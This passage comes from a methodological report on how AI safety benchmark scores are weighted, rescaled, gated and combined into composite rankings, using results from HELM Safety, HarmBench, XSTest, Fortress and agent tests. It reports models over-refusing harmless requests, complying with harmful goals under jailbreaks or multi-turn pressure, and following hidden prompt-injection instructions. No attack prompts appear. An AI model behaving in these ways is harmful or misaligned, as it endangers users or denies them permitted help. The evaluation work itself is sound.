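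Unlike Kelley's formula, this method treats a spread of 0.01 the same on a test with 100 prompts as on one with 50,000, although the second spread is much more likely to be real. An evaluator can avoid this by setting a separate limit for each test, such as twice the standard error of a typical score. For XSTest, that limit would be about 0.016, a little above its actual standard deviation of 0.012.

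### A standard deviation from an earlier cohort

The third method takes the mean and standard deviation from a reference cohort and keeps them fixed. Paruolo and colleagues note that ordinary standardisation makes successive editions of an index hard to compare when the means and variances change. Fixed values solve that problem and stop rankings from depending on which other models are included.

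Because the divisors are constant, the method is equivalent to a weighted average of raw scores, where each test's weight is its nominal weight divided by its reference standard deviation. Each test has its declared influence in the reference cohort, apart from any effects of correlation, but its influence falls if later models' scores bunch together. Suppose an evaluator fixes HarmBench's standard deviation at 0.213, its value in November 2025, and the standard deviation in a later cohort is 0.01. In a composite with four other uncorrelated tests that are still as spread out as before, HarmBench's effective weight would drop from 20% to less than 0.1%.

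The reference cohort must come from a time when the test still separated models. XSTest was already saturated in November 2025, so fixing its standard deviation at that cohort's 0.012 would make the magnified exchange rate permanent. GLM 5.1's score of 0.46 would then be 42 standard deviations below the reference mean. To offset that at equal nominal weights, the model would need a lead of 8.9 on HarmBench, which is scored from 0 to 1.

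The next table applies each method to XSTest, assuming a hypothetical reference standard deviation of 0.10 and a lower limit of 0.05. Claude's lead over Gemini on HarmBench is about 1.3 standard deviations in every row. The last column gives XSTest's effective weight in a composite with four other tests, each with a variance of 1, assuming the tests are uncorrelated.

| Method | Gemini's lead of 0.03 over Claude on XSTest becomes | One XSTest point equals this many HarmBench points | Effective weight of XSTest |
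|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary z-scores | 2.47 | 17.5 | 20% |
| Shrinkage, r = 0.62 | 1.53 | 11 | 8.8% |
| Lower limit of 0.05 | 0.60 | 4.3 | 1.5% |
| Reference standard deviation of 0.10 | 0.30 | 2.1 | 0.4% |

All three repairs work by giving up some of the declared influence. Shrinkage comes closest to the original aim because it keeps a test's full influence when all the spread is real, however small. The other two reduce the influence of any test with a narrow spread, even if the spread is real.

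### Two meanings of a weight

The dispute arises partly because "weight" can mean either an exchange rate between criteria or a criterion's share of influence on the ranking. Kovacic's *Step 5*, a set of training slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists both the relative importance of indicators and the trade-off between them as meanings of weighting.

An evaluator who gives refusal and jailbreak resistance 20% each might mean that ten extra failures in 100 should lower a model's composite score by the same amount on either test. A plain average does this, even when every model passes one of the tests. The evaluator might instead mean that each test should account for a fifth of the variation in composite scores among the models. That generally requires changing the average, which also changes how much a failure lowers the score.

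A test's effective weight is w × Cov(x, C) / Var(C), where w is its nominal weight, x is its score and C is the composite score. The effective and nominal weights are equal only if Cov(x, C) equals Var(C), so they can match for every test only if all the tests have the same covariance with the composite. With equal nominal weights, this happens if the tests have equal variances and every pair has the same correlation, which can be zero.

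With unequal nominal weights, even uncorrelated z-scores have effective weights that differ from the nominal ones. Suppose four such tests have nominal weights of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%. Their effective weights are proportional to the squares of the nominal ones, so the first test contributes 57% of the composite's variance and each of the others 14%. For the two sets of weights to match, the first test would need half the variance of each of the others.

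A saturated test can't meet the condition in a composite that still separates the models, because a test whose scores are less spread out than the composite's always has an effective weight below its nominal weight. In HELM Safety's November 2025 results, the composite had a standard deviation of 0.051, and the four tests other than HarmBench each had one below 0.03. None of those four could have had both an exchange rate and an effective weight equal to its nominal weight.

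In some methods, a test's weight directly represents its importance. Saltelli and colleagues describe one that dates back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. It compares models in pairs. The model with the higher score on a test gets that test's whole weight, and tied models get half each. Claude leads Gemini on three of the five equally weighted tests, so Claude would get 60% of the weight and Gemini 40%. A test keeps its full weight as the models' scores converge but, as in any majority vote between models, a single prompt can decide which model gets it.

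Paruolo and colleagues interpret the weights in a weighted sum as exchange rates. They suggest that makers stop presenting these weights as measures of importance and publish each criterion's measured importance separately. For HELM Safety, that would mean labelling the equal weights as exchange rates and printing XSTest's effective weight of 0.5% beside its nominal 20%. Readers would no longer be misled about XSTest's influence, and the composite scores would stay the same.

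## The view that the test should be replaced or rescaled

The problem may lie in the test itself rather than in the weight given to its scores. Models may still differ in how reliably they refuse dangerous requests, perhaps by enough to matter, even though a set of 100 easy prompts can't show it. If six models pass every prompt, their scores are the same, and no weight can separate them. If the models differ by one or two prompts, a larger weight mostly adds noise.

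On this view, evaluators should keep the criterion in the composite at its nominal weight but change how they measure it. They can write harder questions, or keep the test and convert its scores to a scale on which small differences near 100% count for more.

### A harder version of HarmBench

In 2024, Kaiyom and colleagues ran nine models on both plain HarmBench and an adversarial version. Those models are now old, but few published comparisons show so directly how a harder version of a test affects a ranking.

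| Model | Plain score | Adversarial score | Plain rank | Adversarial rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.981 | 0.879 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.913 | 0.625 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.898 | 0.602 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.849 | 0.765 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.829 | 0.622 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.727 | 0.630 | 6 | 3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.640 | 0.483 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.633 | 0.281 | 8 | 9 |
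| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.451 | 0.314 | 9 | 8 |

The three models with the best plain scores are within 0.083 of one another. On the adversarial version, their scores span 0.277, and GPT-4o mini overtakes two of the three models. The plain scores did not indicate that GPT-4 Turbo would lose a third of its score and GPT-4o mini only a tenth.

The harder, adversarial version mainly helps separate the top models. Across all nine models, the standard deviation rose only from 0.160 to 0.183, because the plain requests already separated the weaker ones. On the harder version, the models in third to sixth place scored between 0.602 and 0.630. If that version also has 321 prompts, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

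### Harder refusal tests

Scale AI's *Fortress* is a more recent refusal test, with expert-written adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and crime. Each prompt has its own list of four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the reply contains usable information. Three judge models answer the questions. The tested model's risk score is the share of questions that get a majority "yes", averaged over all the prompts, so a reply can count as partly harmful. Every adversarial prompt also has a harmless counterpart on a similar topic, which shows whether a model gets a low risk score by refusing too much.

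Risk scores on the leaderboard range from about 8 to 74 out of 100. Three of the models also appear by name in the November 2025 HELM Safety results, where they scored almost the same on SimpleSafetyTests.

| Model | SimpleSafetyTests (higher is safer) | Fortress risk score (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.99 | 40 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.98 | 74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.97 | 55 or 62, depending on the version |

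Models whose scores differ by at most two prompts in 100 on the easy test differ by up to 34 points on the hard one. If an evaluator reversed the Fortress scores, put them on a scale from 0 to 1 and used them in place of SimpleSafetyTests, Llama 4 Maverick would lead Gemini 2.5 Pro in the plain average by between 0.018 and 0.031, instead of trailing it by 0.008.

But SimpleSafetyTests covers self-harm, physical harm and child sexual abuse, while Fortress concentrates on national security and public safety. Swapping them would shift the composite's emphasis from one group of dangers to the other, even though its declared weights would not change.

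Developers' own reports contain similar contrasts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the open-weight model Beam, includes two tests of whether a model acting as an agent with access to tools will take a harmful action. The static test places the model just before an unsafe step in a task. Eight of the 13 models never took that step. In the dynamic test, a simulated malicious user starts with a legitimate request and then presses for something harmful over up to 15 turns. The same eight models complied in 4.4% to 37.0% of cases.

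The dynamic test separates the models much better, but it measures something different because it requires a model to resist pressure. A single practical step towards the harmful goal can count as a failure, even if the model later refuses. Reflection AI publishes both results side by side, which preserves the simpler check.

A test with questions of mixed difficulty may not need replacing so soon. Beam's cybersecurity evaluation has 50 hacking challenges, from 14 easy ones to a single expert one. The report calls the easy ones "effectively saturated" because most models solve nearly all of them. Only one model solved the expert challenge. Total scores still ranged from 6 to 31 because the medium and hard challenges separated the models. Beam solved only nine of the 14 easy challenges, so even those separated it from most other models.

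New tests can also start near their ceiling. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests whether AI agents in companies refuse suspicious requests while completing legitimate ones. Three of the 12 models in its results already score above 0.98 on safety. Akhtar and colleagues found that expert-curated benchmarks resisted saturation better than others, though the groups they compared also differed in age. Expert prompts are expensive, and an evaluator who depends on them has to keep paying for new ones.

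### Linking old scores to new ones

When a test is replaced, a composite's new scores can't be compared with its old ones. If HELM Safety had swapped plain HarmBench for the adversarial version, GPT-4 Turbo's average would have fallen by 0.059 without any change in the model. An evaluator has to run some models on both tests to separate the effect of the new test from changes in the models.

Scoring a single model on both versions of a test can roughly link their results. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), an update of a test of AI agents on office tasks, reports that GPT-4 scored 49% on the original benchmark and 57% on the corrected one, although the corrections affected at most about 14% of the tasks. Because the model was the same, the eight-point rise came from the benchmark. Even with this link, the paper treats as reliable only comparisons between models scored on the corrected version.

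One model is not enough to link two versions of a test when the change between them affects some models more than others. *DEPUTYBENCH* applied two versions of its scoring rules to the same runs. The safety scores of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 stayed the same, while that of Doubao-Seed-Evolving fell from 0.845 to 0.822. An evaluator who used only GPT-6 Astra as the link would conclude that the two versions were interchangeable. The three models whose scores stayed the same also had the highest scores, and their scores probably didn't change because a stricter rule finds few new failures in a model that rarely fails. Models near the ceiling are therefore poor choices for linking tests.

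With several linking models, an evaluator can fit a straight line. The best-fitting line for the nine models that took both versions of HarmBench is:

- adversarial score = 0.98 × plain score − 0.18

This line is typically off by 0.09, more than the range of the top three plain scores. It overestimates GPT-4 Turbo's adversarial score by 0.10 and underestimates GPT-4o mini's by 0.11. The line can convert the average of a similar group of models from one test to the other, but it can't replace running an individual model on the new test. If the two versions measured exactly the same quality, the errors would be much smaller.

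Changing the harness can also make new scores no longer comparable with earlier ones. Reflection AI adapted two public tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material such as an email to redirect an agent. It kept the tasks and graders but ran the models in its own harness, and it warns readers not to compare the results directly with published ones. For a fair comparison, it ran the other models in the same harness.

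The name of a test version can also mislead readers about its difficulty. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, Beam scored 66.1% and Inkling, another open-weight model, scored 54.3%. On a subset of the revised version labelled "hard", they scored 76.5% and 56.9%. Both models scored higher on the supposedly harder tasks, perhaps because the revision removed ambiguous ones. Their gains of 10.4 and 2.6 points suggest that a single correction would not fit both models, but the subset has only 51 tasks, so chance could explain the difference.

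### Reading the answers to easy questions

An old test may provide information beyond its scores. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, examines whether how a model solves an easy task predicts its performance on harder ones.

The researchers simulated saturation with past results, using questions that the three best models of one half-year had all answered correctly. They collected the next half-year's models' correct answers to those questions, including reasoning and tool use where available. A judge model compared these transcripts in pairs with those of older models of known ability. The researchers used the comparisons to predict each new model's ability on harder questions.

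For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the method's squared error was 5.3 times smaller than that of a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the older ones. The method was less reliable for earlier periods. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat the baseline in four of ten periods, and judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025.

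The study covers science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity skills. Refusals may be harder to compare, since a short refusal gives a judge much less to read than a long solution. But if a model's reasoning is visible, it might show whether the model recognised the danger at once or nearly complied.

### Failure rates and log-odds

On the usual scale, 99% and 99.9% are nearly the same score. As failure rates they are 1% and 0.1%, so of a million dangerous requests, one model would comply with 10,000 and the other with 1,000. Reversing the scale is not enough to show this difference in a composite, because the gap is still only 0.9 percentage points. An evaluator has to compare the rates as ratios, and log-odds do this. If p is the pass rate and ln is the natural logarithm:

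- log-odds = ln[ p / (1 − p) ]

| Pass rate | Odds of passing | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 6.91 |

In log-odds, the step from a 99% to a 99.9% pass rate is 2.31, slightly smaller than the step from 90% to 99% and larger than the step from 50% to 90%. A very small gain in the pass rate p raises the log-odds by 1/[p(1 − p)] times the gain, which is 4 times at 50% and about 101 times at 99%.

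Z-scores also magnify small differences on a saturated test, but by an amount that depends on how tightly the cohort's scores bunch together. Log-odds depend only on a model's own pass rate, so adding a new model can't change the order of two others. For the models in the November 2025 HELM Safety results, log-odds also magnify these differences less than z-scores do. HarmBench's standard deviation was 17.5 times XSTest's on the original scale and is 2.9 times XSTest's in log-odds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 now leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 1.82 on HarmBench and trails it by 1.42 on XSTest, so Claude's lead is still the larger of the two, which it was not with z-scores.

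Ratios of failure rates matter most when someone can keep trying. If attempts were independent, a model that fails 1% of the time would have an 87% chance of failing at least once in 200 attempts, compared with 18% for a model that fails 0.1% of the time. Gray Swan, a security company, gave an automated attacker up to 200 attempts per scenario against Beam. According to Reflection AI, individual attempts rarely succeeded, but outside biology and chemistry the attacker found at least one successful route in most scenarios. Reporting the share of scenarios with any success is another way to rescale the result, and it is easier to interpret than log-odds.

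If each failure does the same harm and nobody retries, the original scale is more appropriate. Raising a pass rate from 90% to 99% prevents 90 failures per 1,000 requests, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% prevents nine. On a log-odds scale, the two improvements are about equal, so choosing that scale is partly a judgement about harm.

### What a perfect score can show

A perfect score has no finite log-odds, because the formula divides by zero. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both had perfect scores on SimpleSafetyTests, so using log-odds would give them infinite composite scores, whatever they scored on the other tests.

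The observed failure rate of zero is not the model's true rate. If a model fails a share f of all possible requests, its chance of passing n independent prompts is (1 − f) to the power n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves reasonably possible:

- (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f is about 3/n

| Prompts passed without a failure | Upper limit on the true failure rate |
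|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 321 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

A perfect score on 100 prompts can't show that a model passes 99.9% of the time, or even 99%. A model with a true pass rate of 99% has a 37% chance of a perfect score on such a test. An evaluator would need about 3,000 passes without a failure to support a claim of 99.9%, which is one reason rescaling alone can't fix a short test.

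Reflection AI cautions that 0.00% in its prompt-injection results means only that it observed no successful attacks, and that the true rate may be above zero. Two of the models it tested had no failures in 949 attacked episodes, which would put the upper limit on their failure rate at 0.3% if the episodes were independent. A third model failed once. Converted to log-odds, its score is 6.9, while the other two models' scores are infinite.

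The static agent test has a similar limit. It runs ten scenarios in each of 11 categories, three times each, for a total of 330 results per model. A clean record would therefore give a limit of 0.9%. But the three runs of a scenario probably tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the test would have only 110 independent results per model, and the limit would be 2.7%.

Statisticians often avoid infinite log-odds by adding half a pass and half a failure to each count:

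- adjusted log-odds = ln[ (passes + 0.5) / (failures + 0.5) ]

A perfect score on 100 prompts then becomes 5.30, and a score of 99 becomes 4.19. Adding 0.1 instead of 0.5 would widen the gap between them from 1.1 to 2.4, so the value of a perfect score depends on a constant the evaluator picks. It also depends on the length of the test, since a perfect score on 321 prompts becomes 6.47.

Log-odds magnify chance differences too. Their standard error is roughly 1/√[np(1 − p)], which for a test of 100 prompts is 0.2 at a pass rate of 50% and 1.0 at 99%. The gap between one failure and two is 0.70 in log-odds, which is less than its standard error of about 1.2. With 1,000 prompts, a model with a 99% pass rate would fail about ten and a model with a 99.9% pass rate about one, so the test could usually distinguish them.

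### Item response models

Log-odds treat every prompt as equally hard, whereas item response theory estimates the difficulty of each question. In the Rasch model, θ is a model's ability and z is a question's difficulty, both in units of log-odds:

- probability of passing = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

When the ability equals the difficulty, the probability is 50%. When the ability is 4.6 higher, it is 99%.

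The formula also shows why an easy question adds little information about a model's ability. A question's information about θ is p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of passing. That is 0.25 at 50%, 0.0099 at 99% and 0.001 at 99.9%, so about 25 questions that a model passes 99% of the time provide as much information as one that it passes half the time. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information, which gives 0.2 for 100 questions at 50% and 1.0 for 100 questions at 99%.

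A perfect record has no finite ability estimate here either, because a higher ability always fits it better. If a model passes all 100 questions, each with a difficulty of 0, the probability of that record is 51% at an ability of 5, 91% at 7, and more than 99% at 10.

Models often get the same result on every prompt of a safety test, which leaves them without finite estimates. AIMS's *BOLD*, an entry in the same Stanford data bank as the HELM Safety results, covers 42 models and 994 prompts. The test asks a model to continue a piece of text and marks the prompt as toxic if any continuation is toxic. Ten models had the same result on every prompt, presumably because they never produced toxic text, so they have no finite estimates. The fitting procedure also did not converge. The entry still lists the test's saturation status as "No", presumably because the other models differ.

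An evaluator can get a finite ability estimate for a model with a perfect score by assuming in advance how abilities are distributed. This pulls extreme estimates towards the middle, much as shrinkage does. The assumption then determines how far ahead the models with perfect scores appear.

The Rasch model also can't improve a ranking within a single test. When every model answers the same questions, two models with equal numbers of passes get equal ability estimates, and a model with more passes always gets a higher one. The method becomes useful when models have taken different tests, or when a test gains new questions. If enough models or questions overlap, it can place all the questions on one difficulty scale, so that the old test and its replacement contribute to the same estimate. For example, *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* kept each question's difficulty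 fixed from one half-year to the next to compare new models with older ones.

### Indices built on a single trait

The research organisation Epoch AI applies a related method to whole benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. It treats each benchmark as one question with its own difficulty and slope, and estimates one overall capability for each model. A saturated benchmark can stay in the data because it helps to estimate the capability of older and weaker models, while harder benchmarks are used for the newer ones.

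SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI systems for biological risks, uses the same method for its Bio Capabilities Index. The index is part of a public dashboard that covers more than three years, nine AI companies and over a dozen measures. SecureBio expects the dashboard to show when its tests saturate. It also measures safeguards, such as whether a model refuses high-risk biology requests, and describes these results as an addition to the capability results.

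Both indices summarise capability, where a single underlying trait is a reasonable approximation, because models that are good at one hard task tend to be good at others. Safety is less likely to fit. In the Beam report, GPT-OSS-120B refused or redirected harmful requests in conversation more often than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did, in all 15 categories of harm. The order reversed when the models acted as agents:

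| Measure | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Refused or redirected requests about biological weapons | 78.1% | 59.9% |
| Complied with harmful goals in the dynamic agent test | 47.0% | 4.4% |
| Followed hidden instructions in the first prompt-injection test | 32.5% | 0.0% |

No single safety trait can reproduce this pattern. If GPT-OSS-120B ranks higher on the trait, the index will wrongly predict that it is also the safer agent. If DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranks higher, the index will be wrong about all 15 categories of conversation.

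Some safety criteria conflict with each other. On the Fortress leaderboard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a low risk score of 13 but refuses 21% of harmless requests, while DeepSeek R1 has a risk score of 74 and refuses less than 1%. The Rasch model assumes that higher ability raises the chance of passing every question, but a more cautious AI model may pass more of the dangerous prompts and fail more of the harmless ones.

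The makers of a single-trait index would also lose control of its weights. Each test's influence would depend on how well it fitted the common pattern, so a criterion that differed from the rest could count for very little, however important people thought it was. An evaluator can avoid this by estimating a separate ability for each criterion and combining the abilities with the declared weights. Old and new refusal tests would then share one scale, and refusal would remain a separate part of the composite.

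### Partial credit for tests that are too hard

If no model can complete a test, finer scoring is more useful than harder questions. The UK AI Security Institute has a test that simulates a network attack with 32 steps. No model had finished all 32 before April 2026, so a pass-or-fail score would have been zero for every model, but the number of steps each model completed already distinguished them.

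Suppose three models complete 4, 10 and 20 of 32 steps. Under pass-or-fail marking, all three get a reversed safety score of 1.00. If the evaluator counts steps instead, the scores are 0.88, 0.69 and 0.38. With a nominal weight of 20%, the third model's composite is 0.125 lower than under pass-or-fail marking, even though the model has not completed an attack. When a later model finishes the range, the safety score drops from an already low level instead of falling suddenly from 1.00, as it would if the floor ended the way it did on ARC-AGI-3.

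Separate tests of the component skills can serve the same purpose. In an outside evaluation of Beam, the security company Irregular found average success rates of 43% to 60% on individual hacking tasks, but the model completed none of the longer scenarios that combine such tasks. Reflection AI takes this as evidence that the model has useful skill on narrow tasks but clear limits on autonomous attacks. The scenario result alone would have hidden this skill, though it revealed more about the limits than the task results did.

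Steps are rarely equal in difficulty or danger. If the first 20 steps are routine and the last 12 are hard, a model that completes only the first 20 is much less than 63% of the way to a working attack. An evaluator can weight the steps or estimate their difficulty with an item response model, but nobody can estimate the difficulty of the last steps well until some model has completed them.

Partial credit also fails to separate models when almost no one gets past the first steps. Reflection AI ran a trial in which 20 people without a scientific education tried to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, half using Beam and half using Kimi K3, another open-weight model. An expert marked each plan against 14 weighted indicators. Nine of the ten people who used Beam and eight of the ten who used Kimi K3 scored zero. The mean score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one participant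 earned about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's points. The trial would have needed easier early indicators or many more people to separate the models.

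## The view that basic safety should be a requirement, not a term in a sum

In the May 2026 HELM Safety results, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), GLM 5.1 scored 0.81 on SimpleSafetyTests and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.98. GLM 5.1 still had the higher average, 0.812 against 0.806, mainly because it led by 0.51 on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. Every weighted sum allows a high score on one test to offset a low score on another, whether or not the scores are standardised.

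Some people would reject the trade altogether and make refusing plainly harmful requests a condition that a model must meet before anyone compares its other scores. A car with failed brakes isn't roadworthy, however good its lights are. A test that every model passes has no effect on the ranking, but that isn't a flaw, because the test's purpose is to catch any model that fails.

Kaiyom and colleagues took a similar view when they included SimpleSafetyTests in HELM Safety as a kind of lower bound. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index described passing safety benchmarks as "basic functionality", and the Future of Life Institute says people should treat benchmark performance as a floor.

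### Trading one criterion for another

A method of combining scores is compensatory if a good enough result on one criterion can make up for a bad result on another. Munda and Nardo (2009), in *Noncompensatory/nonlinear composite indicators for ranking countries*, argue that weighted sums are inherently compensatory, so anyone who wants weights to express importance needs a non-compensatory method.

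Munda and Nardo propose comparing countries in pairs by Condorcet's method, in which the country that does better on an indicator gets that indicator's full weight. The final ranking is the one with the most total weight in its favor across all pairs.

With equal weights, this method puts the six models from November 2025 in the same order as the plain average. But it doesn't enforce a minimum standard. If GPT-5 complied with every request in SimpleSafetyTests, scoring 0 instead of 1.00, it would still beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on three of the five tests. Claude would beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on three, and Gemini would beat GPT-5 on three, so three rankings would have equal support. GPT-5 would come first in one of them, while the plain average would put it last, at 0.782.

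The pairwise method is non-compensatory only in that the size of a lead doesn't matter. People who want basic safety to be a requirement want a stronger rule, under which nothing can make up for a serious failure.

### A gate followed by a ranking

The most direct way to impose a requirement is a gate. The evaluator sets a minimum score on the required test, removes every model below it, and ranks the rest on the other tests.

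If models must score at least 0.95 on SimpleSafetyTests, Grok-4 is the only one of the six that fails, and the others keep their order from the plain average. In May 2026, three of the eight models with results would have failed the same requirement: Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.93, Mistral Large at 0.91 and GLM 5.1 at 0.81. GLM 5.1's result lowered its plain average by only 0.038 compared with a perfect score on the test.

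A gate also settles what should happen when a model fails an old test that evaluators keep as a regression check: the model is left out of the ranking. But it makes the trade-off between safety and other scores extreme. At the bar, a single prompt can decide whether a model is ranked at all, while improvement above the bar doesn't count, so developers have no reason to move from 99% to 99.9%. A model that refuses everything would also pass, so the ranking of models that pass needs to include a test of needless refusals, such as XSTest.

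The choice of test matters more for a gate than for a ranking. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) gave twelve models 400 plain harmful requests, then the same requests inside published jailbreak prompts. Phi-3.5-mini complied with 4.8% of the plain requests and 25.4% of the jailbreak versions, so if the gate required 95% refusal, it would pass on the first test and fail on the second. The four models that did best on plain requests complied with about 2% of them and with 9% to 13% of the jailbreak versions.

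The two versions ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Pal concludes that the plain test is misleading about the level of risk but not about the order of the models. A ranking is still usable with that kind of error, but a fixed bar isn't, because whether a model passes depends on its measured level of risk.

### 98 or 99 out of 100

A pass/fail safety requirement can turn small measurement errors into large differences in outcome. In November 2025, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.99 on SimpleSafetyTests and DeepSeek R1 scored 0.98. A 99% requirement would keep Llama 4 Maverick in the ranking and exclude DeepSeek R1 over a difference of 0.01 on a test with only 100 prompts.

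If we treat the two scores as 99 and 98 passes, a standard 95% interval for the true pass rate runs from 94.6% to 99.8% for Llama and from 93.0% to 99.4% for DeepSeek R1. Both intervals include the bar, but they are approximate because the real scores can include partial marks. According to Stanford AIMS, the scores keep the judges' intermediate ratings.

If p is a model's true pass rate and the prompts are independent, the model clears the bar when it fails no prompts or one:

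- probability of clearing the bar = p¹⁰⁰ + 100 × (1 − p) × p⁹⁹

| True pass rate | Chance of at least 99 passes in 100 |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% |
| 99.5% | 91% |
| 99% | 74% |
| 98% | 40% |
| 97% | 19% |
| 95% | 4% |

A model that exactly meets the standard fails the test about a quarter of the time, and one that makes errors twice as often as the standard allows passes 40% of the time. Two models with the same true success rate of 98.5% would get different verdicts about half the time, if their errors were independent.

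A longer test would help, but the evaluator also has to decide who carries the burden of proof. The same 99% bar can mean three things for the six models:

- If the observed score decides, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick pass.
- If a model fails only when its score is clearly below the standard, five pass. A model with a true rate of 99% would have four or more failures only 2% of the time, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's three failures are not enough to exclude it. Grok-4's eight are.
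- If a model passes only when its score clearly shows that it meets the standard, none passes, because even a perfect score on 100 prompts leaves a true failure rate of 3% possible.

There is a good case for using the last option for a safety requirement, because the developer can pay for a longer test and the public bears the harm if a weak model passes.

Errors by the judge can matter just as much. Pal calculates that if the judge wrongly flagged more than about 1.8% of safe replies, those errors alone could account for every success in the best models' plain results. At that error rate, a model that never complied with a harmful request would clear the 99% bar only 46% of the time. Using more prompts would lower that chance, because the model's expected score is 98.2%, which is below the bar.

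*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compared 12 wordings of a judge's instructions on six models. The safest and least safe models ranked the same under every wording, but models in the middle sometimes changed order. For the 100 copyright requests in HarmBench, the wording changed the measured rate of harmful replies by 39.6 percentage points. An evaluator who set a pass mark for that category alone could determine whether a model passed by rewording the instructions.

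A softer limit is possible in some settings. *Safety Game* (2025) studies how to choose among candidate replies from a language model. Its method caps how much expected risk the choice can add compared with a safe fallback reply. On SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals, this did better on all three reported measures than filtering out unsafe replies and picking the most helpful of the rest. The result applies only loosely to gates, because a risk cap can average over many replies, whereas a buyer usually picks one model and has to accept its failures.

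### Choosing the bar

Someone has to choose the pass mark, and small changes to it affect how many models pass. All six models pass SimpleSafetyTests at 0.90, five at 0.95, four at 0.98, three at 0.99 and two at 1.00. No statistical method can identify the right mark, because it depends on how much harm one failure does and how often people will make requests like those in the test.

Defenders of a safety requirement can reply that choosing weights also takes judgement, and that a threshold is easier to debate. A threshold such as "no more than one failure in 100 plainly dangerous requests" makes sense without knowing which other models were tested, unlike a weight of 20%. An evaluator who publishes the threshold before running the test also can't adjust it to suit a favoured model.

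A safety requirement can be so strict that no model meets it. Requiring 0.98 on every HELM Safety test would exclude all six models, since even GPT-5 scored 0.97 on two of the tests, and the composite would then rank none of them. That result may suit a regulator deciding what to allow, but it doesn't help a buyer who must choose one of the six. An evaluator can serve both by publishing whether each model passed and ranking the models that failed in a separate list.

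### The lowest score and lexical order

A minimum rule doesn't need a passing threshold. It uses each model's lowest test score as the total, so strong results on other tests can't raise the total. The table applies this rule and the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores, to the Future of Life Institute's rounded scores from November 2025.

| Model | Plain average | Lowest score | Test with the lowest score | Geometric mean |
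|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.982 | 0.97 | BBQ and XSTest | 0.982 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.970 | 0.92 | HarmBench | 0.970 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.914 | 0.65 | HarmBench | 0.903 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.906 | 0.66 | HarmBench | 0.896 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.866 | 0.47 | HarmBench | 0.836 |
| Grok-4 | 0.838 | 0.40 | HarmBench | 0.797 |

Ranking the models by their lowest scores gives the same order as ranking them by HarmBench, and for five of the six the lowest score is the HarmBench score. HarmBench already supplied 82% of the variance in the plain average, and it determines the minimum almost completely. Llama moves ahead of Gemini because of three or four HarmBench prompts.

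Under a minimum rule, SimpleSafetyTests doesn't set any model's total, even though its requests are the most obvious ones for a safety requirement to cover. Grok-4 scores 0.92 on it and 0.40 on HarmBench, but eight failures on such plain requests may be just as alarming. A minimum rule works as intended only if a given score is equally acceptable on every test, which isn't true of raw scores from tests of different difficulty.

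The minimum rule is also fragile when a test is faulty. In May 2026, BBQ was the lowest-scoring test for five of the eight models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.00. That score may reflect only the format of the model's answers. Counting it would lower the model's plain average from 0.87 to 0.70, but would reduce its total under the minimum rule to zero.

Lexical order, named after the order of words in a dictionary, ranks the criteria by importance. The evaluator compares models on the most important criterion and uses the next only to break ties. If SimpleSafetyTests comes first, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tie for the top place, and the second criterion separates them. Below them, DeepSeek R1 ranks above Gemini 2.5 Pro because of one prompt in 100, even though Gemini leads by 0.18 on HarmBench. Lexical order can therefore give a saturated test more influence on the ranking than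 any weighting would, and most of that influence may be due to chance.

Treating small gaps on the first test as ties can make the ranking circular. Suppose models A, B and C score 1.00, 0.99 and 0.98 on that test, a gap of 0.01 counts as a tie, and C beats B and B beats A on the second test. Then C ranks above B and B above A, but A ranks above C because their gap of 0.02 is too large to be a tie. Grouping scores into fixed bands avoids this problem. With only two bands, above and below a bar, lexical order becomes a gate that still ranks the models that failed it.

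### Multiplying scores

The geometric mean is a compromise between the sum and the minimum. With nominal weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1:

- G = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × …
- ln G = w₁ ln x₁ + w₂ ln x₂ + …

The second line shows that the method is a weighted sum of logarithms, so it responds to ratios between scores. On the HELM results, it ranks the models in the same order as the plain average but lowers the scores of models with low HarmBench scores the most. HarmBench accounts for 87% of the variance after taking logarithms.

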